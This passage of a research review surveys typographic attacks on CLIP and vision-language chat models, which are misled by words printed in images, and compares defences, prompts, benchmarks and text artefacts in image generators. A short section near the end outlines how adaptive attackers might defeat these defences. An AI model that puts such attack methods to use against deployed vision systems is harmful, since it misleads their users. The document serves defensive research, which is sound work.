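Because the prefix belongs to the text side, it can work with other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui trained it with the original CLIP and used it without retraining in a RegionCLIP model of the same architecture, which finds objects by comparing regions of an image with captions. A correction learned for CLIP's image encoder may not fit RegionCLIP, which uses a fine-tuned version of that encoder.

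They added words inside every object's box in the standard COCO and LVIS datasets. The scores are average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. When RegionCLIP received the correct boxes and only had to label them, the words lowered its COCO score from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. On LVIS, the score fell from 50.2 to 31.9 and recovered to 38.1. The prefix changed scores on clean images by at most 0.3 points.

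The prefix therefore recovered 34% to 40% of the loss. When RegionCLIP had to propose the boxes itself, as it would in practice, the prefix recovered only about 18%, raising the COCO score from 11.0 to 14.4, compared with a clean score of 29.6.

Another advantage is that users can keep the embeddings they have already computed for a large image collection, whereas methods that change the image encoder require recomputing them.

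### Defense-Prefix against Dyslexify

Hufe and colleagues used OpenCLIP's ViT-L to compare Defense-Prefix with Dyslexify, their method of switching off the attention heads that carry information about written words. They trained the prefix for this model on ImageNet-100 images with added words.

| Test images | Original model | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 with real notes) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
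| Materzyńska and colleagues (180 with real notes) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 with real notes) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean food | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Clean aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Which method scores higher depends on how the results are averaged. Weighting the three collections of photographs equally gives Defense-Prefix 72.3% and Dyslexify 69.3%. Weighting every photograph equally gives 65.9% and 70.0%, against 54.5% for the original model. Defense-Prefix leads in the first calculation because of the collection of 180 photographs, which contains only eight different misleading words. It also gained most on photographs from this collection in Azuma and Matsui's own tests, and neither study explains why.

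On clean images, Defense-Prefix gained 1.9 points on ImageNet-100 but lost 0.7 on food and 3.4 on aircraft, where Dyslexify lost about half as much. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the prefix learned something that helps classify ImageNet-100 images in general but does not carry over to other images. This is plausible, since the prefix was trained on ImageNet-100. Dyslexify also used ImageNet-100, to choose its heads, but that gave it much less opportunity to adapt to the categories.

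The two methods could be combined, since one changes the caption embeddings and the other changes the image embedding, but Hufe and colleagues don't report doing so.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) later tested Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on 8,558 images with misleading text, but it used a different CLIP model for each, so the results can't show which method is better. Defense-Prefix corrected 39% of the errors that the text had caused, but made wrong 3.2% of the answers that had been right despite the text. Dyslexify corrected 58% of such errors and made 1.9% of the right answers wrong.

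### Giving the instruction to the image encoder

CLIP's limitation comes from its design, and a different encoder can avoid it. Mao and colleagues built one that receives an instruction with the image, so its embedding can describe either the picture or the writing. Instructing the encoder to ignore the text made it more accurate on ImageNet photos with the wrong category name pasted on them.

### Asking a chat model to describe the picture

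An instruction can affect how a chat model uses the picture. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,570 questions about objects, colours, counting and everyday reasoning, using each image with and without a wrong answer printed on it. The table gives the average accuracy of LLaVA 1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the last column, they added the words "unaffected by typographic texts" to the instruction.

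| Instruction | Clean image | Wrong answer printed | Printed, with the added warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.3% | 45.2% | not tested |
| Focus on the visual aspects, then answer directly | 88.6% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Describe the image, then answer | 93.4% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Describe it in detail, look again for what was missed, then answer | 92.3% | 74.0% | 78.1% |

The warning had no effect when the model had to answer immediately. It added 8 points when the model first wrote a description and 4 when it wrote a longer one. LLaVA 1.6 also did better when it described the picture first, even without the warning. Its accuracy on the altered images was then 75.6% to 81.2%, compared with 54.0% when it answered directly and 56.8% when it was told to focus on visual aspects.

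Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to attention shifting from the printed text to the rest of the picture, and to the model being able to consult the description it has written. The second explanation fits the results better, since telling LLaVA 1.6 to look at the visual aspects did little until the model had to write something down. Once the answer contains "a clock on a shelf", typed text as well as the picture supports the correct object, and these small models give typed text a lot of weight. A description that repeated the misleading word would presumably favor the wrong answer.

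The experiment shows that prompt wording can matter a great deal, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it gives little evidence of how much current models need such prompts.

### Telling a model to ignore the word

Telling a model to ignore the written word can work less well than simply asking for the ink colour. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B on images of colour words in contradicting ink, using two prompts. The longer prompt described the image as a single English word in coloured ink and continued, "Ignore the written word and answer ONLY the ink color". With this prompt, the model named the ink colour correctly in 31.1% of the images, compared with 60.0% when it was asked, "What is the ink color of the text in the image?"

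Teker and colleagues guess that mentioning the word primes the model to attend to it. Nine further wordings give this only mixed support:

| Wording | Named the ink |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| Identify only the colour of the ink used in the image | 88% |
| Return only the ink colour shown in the image | 83% |
| The short question from the first test | 58% |
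| State the ink colour of the printed word | 48% |
| Name the colour of the ink, not the written word | 45% |
| State the ink colour of the letters | 37% |
| Read the image and give only the ink colour | 31% |
| Ink colour only | 24% |

The three best wordings never mention a word, which fits the priming idea, but the three worst don't mention one either. All three of those did worse than the wording that told the model to disregard the written word. Results for two requests for the colour of the letters, which mean the same to a person, differed by 60 points.

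Another possibility is that the model is close to undecided. If the ink and the word have nearly equal support on most images, small differences in wording can change many answers, whatever the wording means. The long prompt also differs from the short one in several ways, including its length and its opening sentence about an English word. Removing only the instruction to ignore the word would have tested the priming explanation directly, but Teker and colleagues don't report that test.

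The scores in the table are all whole percentages, so they probably cover all 100 images, including the ten on which word and ink agree. If the model got those ten right, its accuracy on the contradicting images ranged from about 16% to 97%. The upper figure shows that Qwen2-VL can identify the ink color, but it isn't a fair estimate of what a developer would achieve, because the developer would have to find the right wording before knowing the answers.

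### Inspecting the text first

Lu and colleagues tested newer models with a 2025 prompt by Qraitem and colleagues. The prompt first has the model look for suspicious text or logos in the image, then repeats the question along with what the model found. The table shows accuracy without and with this prompt. The second set of images has misleading text planned to fit into the scene, and the third has text that a chat model proposed as misleading. The last column also includes SCAM's digital words.

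| Chat model | Handwritten notes (SCAM) | Text fitted to the scene | Text proposed by a model | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% → 96.6% | 71.9% → 83.3% | 17.1% → 19.0% | 46.8% → 52.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% → 86.9% | 72.3% → 79.6% | 11.3% → 14.4% | 43.8% → 46.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% → 89.4% | 59.3% → 80.7% | 4.5% → 10.7% | 33.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% → 99.7% | 86.8% → 93.4% | 54.8% → 50.8% | 72.7% → 71.9% |

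Lu and colleagues describe prompting as much weaker than their own method, and the last column supports this. The third set dominates that column because it contains more than half of the images. The inspection prompt helped every model by 7 to 21 points on text fitted to the scene, but it did little where the models were already failing on most images.

Inspection can also cause errors. LLaVA-OneVision gave wrong answers on 13% of the images it had answered correctly without the prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7%. Perhaps the inspection sometimes copies the misleading word into the prompt, so the model reads it as typed text as well as in the image.

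### Step-by-step reasoning about videos

Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, tested whether reasoning step by step helps, as describing a picture may. They used videos in which a false statement appears on screen, such as one that a person is cutting metal when the person is securing wooden beams. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B questions with four possible answers, using prompts that guided it through the visual content before it answered.

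With contradicting text on screen, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 29.5% on one source of videos, from 28.4% to 29.0% on a second and from 12.1% to 12.6% on a third. Since 12.6% is well below the 25% that guessing would give, the text was steering the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any special prompt, scored between 60% and 73% on the same three sources.

The same reasoning prompts raised Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy, which also covers videos with truthful text or none, by 9 to 21 points, so they did have some effect. Reasoning may help only when the model can tell what is happening without the text. LLaVA could probably recognise a clock before it considered the word "taxi". Judging how often something happens in a video is harder, and a model that cannot see the events clearly may base its reasoning on the sentence that describes them.

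Reasoning worked better when combined with fine-tuning on similar conflicts. On the first set of videos, fine-tuning alone gave 31.0%, and fine-tuning with the reasoning prompts gave 55.9%. On the third set, the figures were 16.2% and 23.7%. The paper prints the same 55.9% for the second set, and several other figures in that row also match the first set's, so the row is probably a copying error.

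None of these studies reports a warning in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model before users write to it. Deng and colleagues gave their warning about typed passages with each question. A standing warning would also have to avoid discouraging the model from reading text that the user wants read.

### Replacing the word instead

Lu and colleagues' own method changes the writing in the image rather than the instruction. They developed it after altering the misleading text in 600 images and testing two chat models. The models got 57.1% right with the original text and 64.6% when the researchers kept the wording but blurred, faded, rotated or shrank the text or changed its font. When they deleted the text or replaced it with something meaningless or neutral, accuracy was 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on images without added text.

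Their method asks the chat model which pieces of text in the image could influence its answer, then replaces them with words unrelated to the question or the picture. It does this twice, with different replacement words, to produce two edited images. If the model gives the same answer to both, the method uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer. Accuracy on all 8,558 images rose to between 63% and 86%, depending on the model, and at most 1.1% of previously correct answers became wrong.

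The second edited image helps preserve performance on questions that depend on reading. If someone asks what a street sign says, the two replacements should lead to different answers, so the method falls back on the original image. On such questions about untampered images, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its normal score, compared with 40% when the method made only one edit.

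## Suppressing written words by training or editing the model

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses a road scene to illustrate the problem with teaching a model to ignore all writing. To judge whether the car can proceed, the model should look at what is on the road and ignore a misleading word added to the picture. To say what the speed limit is, it has to read the sign. A model with no defence gets the first question wrong, but one that has learned to ignore all writing fails on the second.

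A defence needs separate scores for ignoring text and for reading it. Most work on CLIP reports only the first, along with accuracy on clean photographs, which is a poor measure of reading because the objects in them are usually recognisable without words. That is reasonable for a classifier that never has to read, but users ask a chat model some questions that require reading the text and others that require ignoring it, often about the same picture.

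### Fine-tuning, then averaging the weights

The most direct remedy is to train the model on pictures with misleading words. Fine-tuning on one task tends to damage others, though, and Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed a simple way to limit the damage, which they called PAINT. They fine-tune CLIP on the new task and then average the weights from before and after:

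θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. They try values in between and keep the one with the best average accuracy on the new task and a task the model already did well, usually ImageNet. Changing α later requires no further training.

Averaging works because the two curves bend at different points. The table shows this for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned to read handwritten digits, one of nine tasks for which the researchers list results at each α.

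| α | Handwritten digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 57.2% |

Moving the weights a quarter of the way from their original to their fine-tuned values gave nearly all of the gain and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 11 points for full fine-tuning. Interpolating between two networks' weights is not guaranteed to produce a working model, but it often does when one network was fine-tuned from the other. Interpolation works better in larger models, whose weights change less during fine-tuning.

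To reduce the effect of misleading words, the researchers fine-tuned the model on photographs of scenes with wrong category names written on them. They tested the averaged model on 110 photographs of objects with real notes, the PAINT collection that later studies have used. Accuracy rose by 41 points for a ViT-L/14, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. None of the test categories had appeared in training, so the model had learned something general about notes. Larger models were easier to mislead at first but also easier to repair.

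The writing in this training set was always wrong, so training did not reward the model for keeping its ability to read. The model was tested only on images with misleading words and on ImageNet.

### Switching off features and circuits

Editing removes part of what the model computes and leaves its weights unchanged. Joseph and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the text features in a ViT-B/32, then switched them off. They counted a feature as a text feature if adding a wrong word to the photographs raised its average activation by more than 1, or if its direction had a cosine above 0.2 with that of a feature already chosen. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so 0.2 is more than chance would usually produce.

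The table compares the edit with Defense-Prefix, the learned token that goes before the category name in each caption.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Text features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The edit alone is ahead only on the PAINT photographs, by about one picture in 110, although Joseph and colleagues describe their result as beating the state of the art. Combining the edit with the prefix did no better on RTA-100 than the prefix alone, even though the edit changes the image embedding and the prefix changes the captions, so the two methods probably correct many of the same photographs.

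The researchers edited only the last layer. In their other experiments, such as telling men from women without relying on blond hair, the best layer was usually an earlier one, so trying other layers might have improved the result. They did not test whether the edited model could still read.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) suggests that an edit can also work early in the network. It traces the *circuit*, the set of connected components that carries a written word through the model, and weakens it. The edit reduced the success rate of attacks on ImageNet photographs from about 39% to 2.8% with large text and 1.6% with small text, with only a marginal loss of accuracy on clean images. These results are for settings that cut the success rate by about 90% or more, so low rates are expected and the small loss of accuracy is more informative.

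Weakening the circuit only in early layers also made attacks succeed less often. Hufe and colleagues found that information about the word reaches the class token mostly in the second half of the network. These findings are compatible if early layers assemble the letters in the image patches and later layers copy the result to the class token.

### A benchmark that asks for both

Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench (short for "read or ignore") to score both abilities on the same photographs. They started from TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a picture. Its photographs come from a collection that also lists the objects in each one, so the researchers could add a question about an object to every picture. They then made altered copies, which gives four situations:

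- a question about an object, with the photograph unaltered
- the same question, with the name of an absent object printed on the photograph
- a question about the text, with the photograph unaltered
- the same question, with a false answer printed elsewhere in the photograph

For object questions, the printed name comes from one of three levels of similarity to the right answer. The hardest level uses a close relative, such as "fire hydrant" for a traffic sign. For text questions, a language model wrote a plausible but false answer, such as "Go" for a sign that says "Stop". The researchers placed the false answer at a medium or long distance from the real text, because closer placements could confuse people too. They never covered existing writing. The test set has 3,166 photographs and 34,826 questions.

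They compared six open chat models in four conditions. The first left the model unaltered, and the second used Cheng and colleagues' prompt, which has the model describe the picture before answering. The other two each trained the model on 16,000 examples. In one training set, every example was a question about an object, paired with a misleading word, so ignoring the text was always right. In the other, half of the examples were questions about text with a false answer nearby, so the model had to read some of the text and reject the rest.

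Each cell in the table gives accuracy on four-choice object questions with a misleading word, followed by the score for reading text in unaltered photographs.

| Chat model | Unaltered | Describe first | Trained to ignore | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 73.7 / 49.5 | 71.4 / 46.1 | 98.1 / 30.3 | 97.9 / 53.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 68.3 / 54.5 | 78.7 / 50.5 | 97.6 / 15.3 | 97.0 / 53.2 |
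| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9 / 84.6 | 76.1 / 71.4 | 99.0 / 80.9 | 98.5 / 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4 / 84.0 | 64.0 / 72.1 | 98.7 / 68.5 | 98.7 / 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2 / 65.5 | 73.8 / 70.0 | 98.8 / 58.5 | 98.6 / 81.3 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3 / 72.3 | 57.6 / 71.1 | 94.9 / 35.4 | 93.3 / 68.9 |

Without the misleading word, the unaltered models answered 92% to 97% of the object questions correctly. Reading skill did not predict which models would be misled. Qwen3-VL reads far better than LLaVA 1.5 7B but was misled about as often.

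Training only on misleading words lowered every model's reading score, by amounts ranging from under 4 points for Qwen2.5-VL to 39 for the larger LLaVA. Waseda and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way loses its ability to read, which fits LLaVA and SmolVLM much better than Qwen2.5-VL. Training on both kinds of question kept reading scores within 4 points of the original or raised them. Llama's 16-point gain probably comes partly from practice with short answers in the expected form, since the score depends on matching what people wrote.

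Other models also do badly on the object questions. Liu and colleagues ran the same four-choice test on unaltered models and got 65.0% for Qwen3-VL 30B, 53.1% for InternVL3.5 14B and 48.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Neither study tested the leading commercial models.

RIO-Bench also asks models to list the objects in a picture in their own words. An answer gets a point if the name of a real object is among the five category names most similar to it, and loses one if the printed word is among them. Llama's score fell from 57.6 on clean pictures to 13.0 on altered ones, and training on both kinds of question raised it to 53.2. But a correct answer can also lose its point if the printed word is similar to the right one, which is probably why the trained models still score well below their clean-picture result at the hardest level.

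### What the training may have taught

After training only on pictures with misleading words, all six models scored higher on pictures with the hardest words than on pictures with no words. Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.4% on clean pictures and 99.7% on those with a closely related name printed on them. A model that ignored the word would do equally well on both, so scores near 99% on misleading pictures may not show that the models learned to ignore the words.

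A likely explanation is the question format. The printed word is always one of the three wrong options, so a model can learn to rule out whichever option is printed in the picture. At the hardest level, this removes the most tempting wrong option and makes the question easier than the clean version. The models trained on both kinds of question show the same pattern in four of six cases. If they use this rule, a sticker with the *correct* name would lead them to reject the right answer.

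The false answers in the text questions have a similar weakness, because they are always white letters with a black outline. A model could learn to distrust that style without judging which text belongs to the scene. The training and test pictures come from the same program, and Waseda and colleagues don't report results on handwritten notes. Tests with correct labels and with other kinds of lettering would show how much of the gain is real.

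The researchers also compared training the image encoder with training the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, training only the language model gave 98.5% accuracy on the misleading pictures and a reading score of 83.2, almost as good as training both. Training only the encoder lowered accuracy on the misleading pictures from 65.9% to 62.3% and left both reading scores unchanged. They conclude that the language model's reasoning governs when to use text.

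A simpler reason to expect this result is that the encoder in these models processes the picture without the question as input. It produces the same vectors whether the user asks about the monitor or the brand name on it, so it can make the object or the letters clearer, but it can't favor one over the other depending on the question. An encoder that takes an instruction along with the picture, like the one Mao and colleagues built, doesn't have this limit.

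### Editing the picture for each question

QuISE, the method from Lu and colleagues, replaces influential words in two copies of the picture and accepts a new answer only if both copies lead to it. What it ignores depends on the question, and it needs no access to the model's weights. To find out what kind of replacement is harmless, the researchers first replaced misleading text in 1,810 pictures with words that were relevant or irrelevant to the question, and that did or didn't fit the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, for instance, any colour name is relevant.

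Relevance to the question mattered most. Among relevant replacements, those that fitted the picture gave accuracy 10 to 12 points higher than those that didn't. Among irrelevant replacements, fitting the picture made little difference. QuISE therefore uses words unrelated to either the question or the picture.

To choose the replacement words, a program takes a fixed list of abstract words and drops any that overlap with the question, the answers or the original text. The chat model then checks the rest against the question and a copy of the picture with the text removed, and rejects any doubtful ones. A separate text detector locates the words to replace. If any step fails, QuISE returns the answer for the original picture.

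QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading text had caused. It did worst on images whose misleading text a chat model had proposed. On these images, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 63.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 54.8% to 76.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, but from 4.5% to only 39.2% for InternVL3.5.

The choice of replacement words explains few of QuISE's remaining errors. Deleting the selected text was only 0.9 to 2.5 points more accurate than QuISE, so most of these errors must persist even without that text. In some cases, the chat model or the detector probably missed the misleading text. The chat model has to recognise which words could mislead it, and a model that misjudges the picture may also fail to recognise those words.

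On questions about text in untampered pictures, QuISE kept 37 to 42 percentage points more of the normal score than deletion did. Adding a third copy and requiring all three answers to agree raised the share of the normal score that Qwen2.5-VL kept from 80% to 83%, but lowered the share of corrected errors from 74% to 72%. Some loss is hard to avoid, since a model that can't read a sign may guess the same wrong answer from the scene both times.

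On photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects, QuISE changed none of 9,006 answers from right to wrong. Few of these pictures are likely to contain text relevant to the question, so QuISE may have edited hardly any of them. The method is slow because each edited answer requires about five calls to the chat model as well as runs of the other programs.

### Gains and costs on a common scale

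The studies use different models and pictures, but several also ran Defense-Prefix, so it is a useful baseline for comparing them. The table shows how many points each method added to CLIP's accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and how many Defense-Prefix added on the same model and pictures. The first two rows come from Azuma and Matsui, and the last two are Liu and colleagues' averages over five OpenCLIP models. "Forgetting matrix" is Materzyńska and colleagues' projection, and concept localisation is Liu and colleagues' method for choosing which attention heads to edit.

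| Method | Pictures | Gain | Prefix's gain | Change on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | Ten datasets with added words | +15.3 | +9.6 | −2.0 |
| Forgetting matrix | Ten datasets with added words | +2.8 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| Text features off | RTA-100 | +6 | +7 | −0.7 |
| Dyslexify | RTA-100 | +11.9 | +8.5 | −0.2 |
| Concept localisation | RTA-100 | +16.5 | +8.5 | −0.5 |

PAINT and concept localisation beat the prefix by the widest margins, but PAINT loses more on clean images. One advantage of the prefix, not shown in the table, is that it leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a user who wants CLIP to read can go back to ordinary captions. By contrast, Dyslexify, which switches off attention heads, more than halved a ViT-B's accuracy at matching pictures of words.

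The gains from editing the encoder mostly disappear in chat models. On RIO-Bench's object questions with misleading words, Liu and colleagues' edit raised Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7%. Waseda and colleagues' training on both kinds of question raised it from 72.4% to 98.7% on the same test, while the prompt to describe the picture first lowered it to 64.0%. The difference is large even if a shortcut inflates the training result. Lu and colleagues did not run QuISE on RIO-Bench, but it added 13 to 31 points on the pictures they used. Users can apply QuISE and prompts to closed models, whereas training and editing require access to the weights.

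### Attackers who know the defence

Few researchers have tested these methods against attackers who know how they work. Hufe and colleagues considered such a test infeasible for Dyslexify, and Lu and colleagues used attack pictures that other groups had made before QuISE existed.

An attacker who can see the model's answers could keep trying words. If a defence left each word a 1.6% chance of misleading the model, the rate for small text in *Seeing Through Circuits*, fifty different words would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent attempts. Some photographs may resist every word, which would lower that figure, while starting with words known to be effective would raise it.

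The QuISE defence falls back on the original picture whenever a step fails, so lettering that the chat model can read but the text detector misses might defeat it. The obvious way to attack a model trained on RIO-Bench is to print the right answer on the object and see whether the model rejects it.

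## Unwanted words in generated images

A classifier can mistake a written word for the thing it names, and an image generator can make the reverse mistake: it can write a thing's name instead of drawing it, or do both. When Materzyńska and colleagues gave a CLIP-guided generator the prompt "peas", it drew something like peas and also spelled out the word. It did the same with "time", "focus" and "police".

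### Pictures optimised to please CLIP

That generator combines two networks. VQGAN turns a grid of codes into a picture, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches the prompt. The program starts from random codes z and adjusts them step by step to maximise

s = cos( f(G(z)), g(T) )

where G(z) is the picture, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and T is the prompt. Round green shapes raise this score, and so do the letters P-E-A-S, because CLIP learned from captions that repeat the words in their images. Nothing in the formula favours one over the other, and a picture can contain both. The letters may be worth a lot. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a bare word on a blank background matched its typed form better than web images matched their captions once the researchers had painted over the repeated words.

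To measure the lettering, Materzyńska and colleagues generated pictures for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings, using ordinary CLIP and each of their two projections of its embedding space. The "learn to spell" projection keeps mainly the writing, and the "forget to spell" projection discards most of it. They then ran a character-recognition program on the pictures and counted a detection if the word it found covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

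"Learn to spell" led to 25.43% more text detections than ordinary CLIP and 54.92% more than "forget to spell". If these are percentage points, "forget to spell" reduced detections by about 29 points relative to ordinary CLIP. The counting rule is loose about spelling and strict about size, so the rates themselves mean little. But VQGAN was the same throughout and only the CLIP score changed, so the differences in lettering must come from CLIP.

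Ordinary CLIP was more likely to produce lettering for nonsense strings such as "vfnpcd" than for real words, probably because the program can depict "peas" by drawing peas, while the only obvious way to depict "vfnpcd" is to spell it out.

A low detection count does not prove that a remedy works. When "forget to spell" was trained without the orthogonality term, detections fell close to zero, but every picture had collapsed into the same red pattern. The better version, trained with that term, still left letter-like textures that looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet.

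Changing only the text embedding also helps. With the learned prefix from Azuma and Matsui in front of the prompt, VQGAN and CLIP still drew peas, corn and flowers but no longer wrote their names. They drew nonsense strings instead, so the prefix had broken the link to the particular word but had not removed the tendency to draw letters. *SpectralCLIP* (2023) reports that unwanted words also appear in style transfer, where a program repaints a photograph to match a typed description. The method filters out the frequencies of CLIP's embedding sequence that contain most of these artefacts, and this also suppressed written words in pictures generated from prompts.

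### Redrawing the labelled apple

A generator can also show what CLIP's embedding retains from a mislabelled photograph. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 first turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and then a second stage, the *decoder*, draws a picture from that embedding. The decoder can instead start from the embedding of a real photograph. It then draws variations that keep what the embedding records and differ in the rest.

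Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, tried this with the labelled apple. Their CLIP model gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 100% for the plain apple. With the "iPod" note attached, it gave "iPod" 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. From the photograph with the "iPod" note, the decoder still drew mostly apples and never an iPod. A note reading "pizza" lowered the probability of "Granny Smith" only to 94.33%.

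CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so odds of 5,000 to 1 need a similarity gap of only 0.085 and don't show that the apple has vanished from the embedding. The test supports Rohin Shah's objection that the embedding might represent both the fruit and the note. It also suggests that writing "iPod" moves the embedding to a different place than a picture of an iPod would, consistent with the small overlap Gjølbye and colleagues measured between written names and their objects.

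The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Ramesh and colleagues describe the outcome but don't count the pictures that showed it. Second, they describe making variations from both the embedding and a noise pattern, which they get by running the decoder backwards on the original photograph. That pattern holds details that the embedding lacks. Random steps during generation erase some of these details, but if the apple images were made this way, part of the fruit could have come from the noise pattern instead of the embedding. Starting from fresh noise would rule this out.

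### Generators that don't maximise a CLIP score

Most recent generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at each step. A network predicts each change from the unfinished picture and the encoded prompt. No step scores the picture on its similarity to the prompt. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) notes that FLUX, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3 combine several text encoders, including CLIP-style models and the language model T5, and produce far more legible text than earlier diffusion models.

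These models can still draw words from the prompt as text in the image, and the most likely reason is again their training captions. If a poster's caption quotes the poster's text, the model learns that words in a prompt should sometimes appear as text in the image. This is an inference from what happens in CLIP, and testing it would require training a generator without such captions.

Controlled measurements are scarce. The best is in *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares image generators before and after further training on several goals at once. The study used 1,633 prompts that neither ask for text nor describe anything likely to carry it, and generated three pictures for each, or 4,899 per model. It counted prompt words as repeated if the text in a picture contained two neighbouring content words or any six consecutive characters from the prompt. A picture of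 peas labelled "peas" would therefore usually not be counted.

In the table, DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD are two ways of merging specialist models, each trained for one goal, into a single generator. The last column is a separate score for how accurately the model writes text when a prompt asks for it.

| Generator | Pictures with any text | Pictures repeating the prompt | Score for requested text |
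|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 166 | 21 | 0.53 |
| with DiffusionOPD | 699 | 218 | 0.93 |
| with Flow-OPD | 238 | 66 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 177 | 8 | 0.59 |
| with DiffusionOPD | 266 | 44 | 0.93 |
| with Flow-OPD | 276 | 54 | 0.91 |

The original models rarely repeat their prompts as text in the picture. Stable Diffusion did so in 0.4% of pictures, and training with DiffusionOPD raised this to 4.4%, probably in part because one of the training goals was accurate lettering. But Flow-OPD rendered text nearly as well with less than a third as many unwanted repetitions, so a model can learn accurate lettering without adding text so often when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

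Training on rewards may also bring back the weakness of VQGAN and CLIP. Another goal was a high PickScore, which predicts which picture people would prefer and is computed by a fine-tuned CLIP. If pictures that spell out the prompt get higher scores, training will encourage them. Wang and colleagues don't test this, but the model with the most unwanted text had a higher PickScore than the original, so the words evidently did little to lower its score. They also cite Black and colleagues (2024), in which a generator trained on a vision-language model's reward printed "sixx ttutttas" over a picture of eight turtles.

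Wang and colleagues' method combines the further training with a cut in drawing steps from forty to four. It repeated the prompt in 94 pictures, or 84 with a refined training target. That is well below DiffusionOPD's 218, but still four times the original model's count.

### Prompts with nothing to draw

The wording of the prompt mattered more than any of these training methods. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts phrased like slogans or titles and 100 descriptions of scenes with nothing to write on, then ran each prompt four times on six four-step generators. With the slogans and titles, repeated words from the prompt appeared in 17% of pictures from the least affected model and 82% from the most affected. With the scene descriptions, no model produced any repeated words.

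A prompt such as "the dawn of a new day" gives the model little to depict, much like the nonsense strings, although a sunrise would fit. It also resembles the text on a poster, and some people who type it may want a poster, so it is too strict to call every image that contains the prompt's words a failure.

Adding "no text" to the prompt removes that ambiguity, yet it does not always work. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TangPoetryBench*, had four commercial generators illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems in the style of a traditional painting. Each prompt contained the whole poem and forbade any text. Of the 1,280 pictures, 119 broke the rule, with large differences between generators:

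| Generator | Lines from the poem | Fake or irrelevant characters |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 36 | 8 |
| Midjourney v7 | 2 | 71 |

Seedream mostly copied the poem, which is the "peas" error on a larger scale. Midjourney's invented characters must have another cause, which may well be the requested style, since traditional Chinese paintings often include calligraphy. Hu and colleagues did not count artists' seals, and they counted invented characters only if software could recognise them, so they may have missed illegible scribbles.

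Telling a generator not to include text might make some generators add more of it. Captions seldom describe what a picture lacks, so training data contains few examples of "no" and many of "text" paired with pictures of writing. Hu and colleagues included the instruction in every prompt, so their results can't show whether it helped or hurt. The clean results from gpt-image-1 and Nano Banana Pro show that some generators can follow it.

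Speech can apparently have a similar effect in video. Google warned users of its Veo 3 model in 2025 that speech could trigger subtitles and said it was working on the problem. Many online videos with speech have subtitles burned into the picture, so the model may have learned to associate speech with subtitles.

### Negative prompts

Users of diffusion models often list unwanted things in a separate *negative prompt*, such as "text, letters, watermark". This builds on *classifier-free guidance*, in which the model makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

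v = v(∅) + w · [ v(c) − v(∅) ]

Here v is the predicted change to the picture and w is the guidance scale. Negative prompting puts the unwanted content n in place of the empty prompt:

v = v(n) + w · [ v(c) − v(n) ] = w · v(c) − (w − 1) · v(n)

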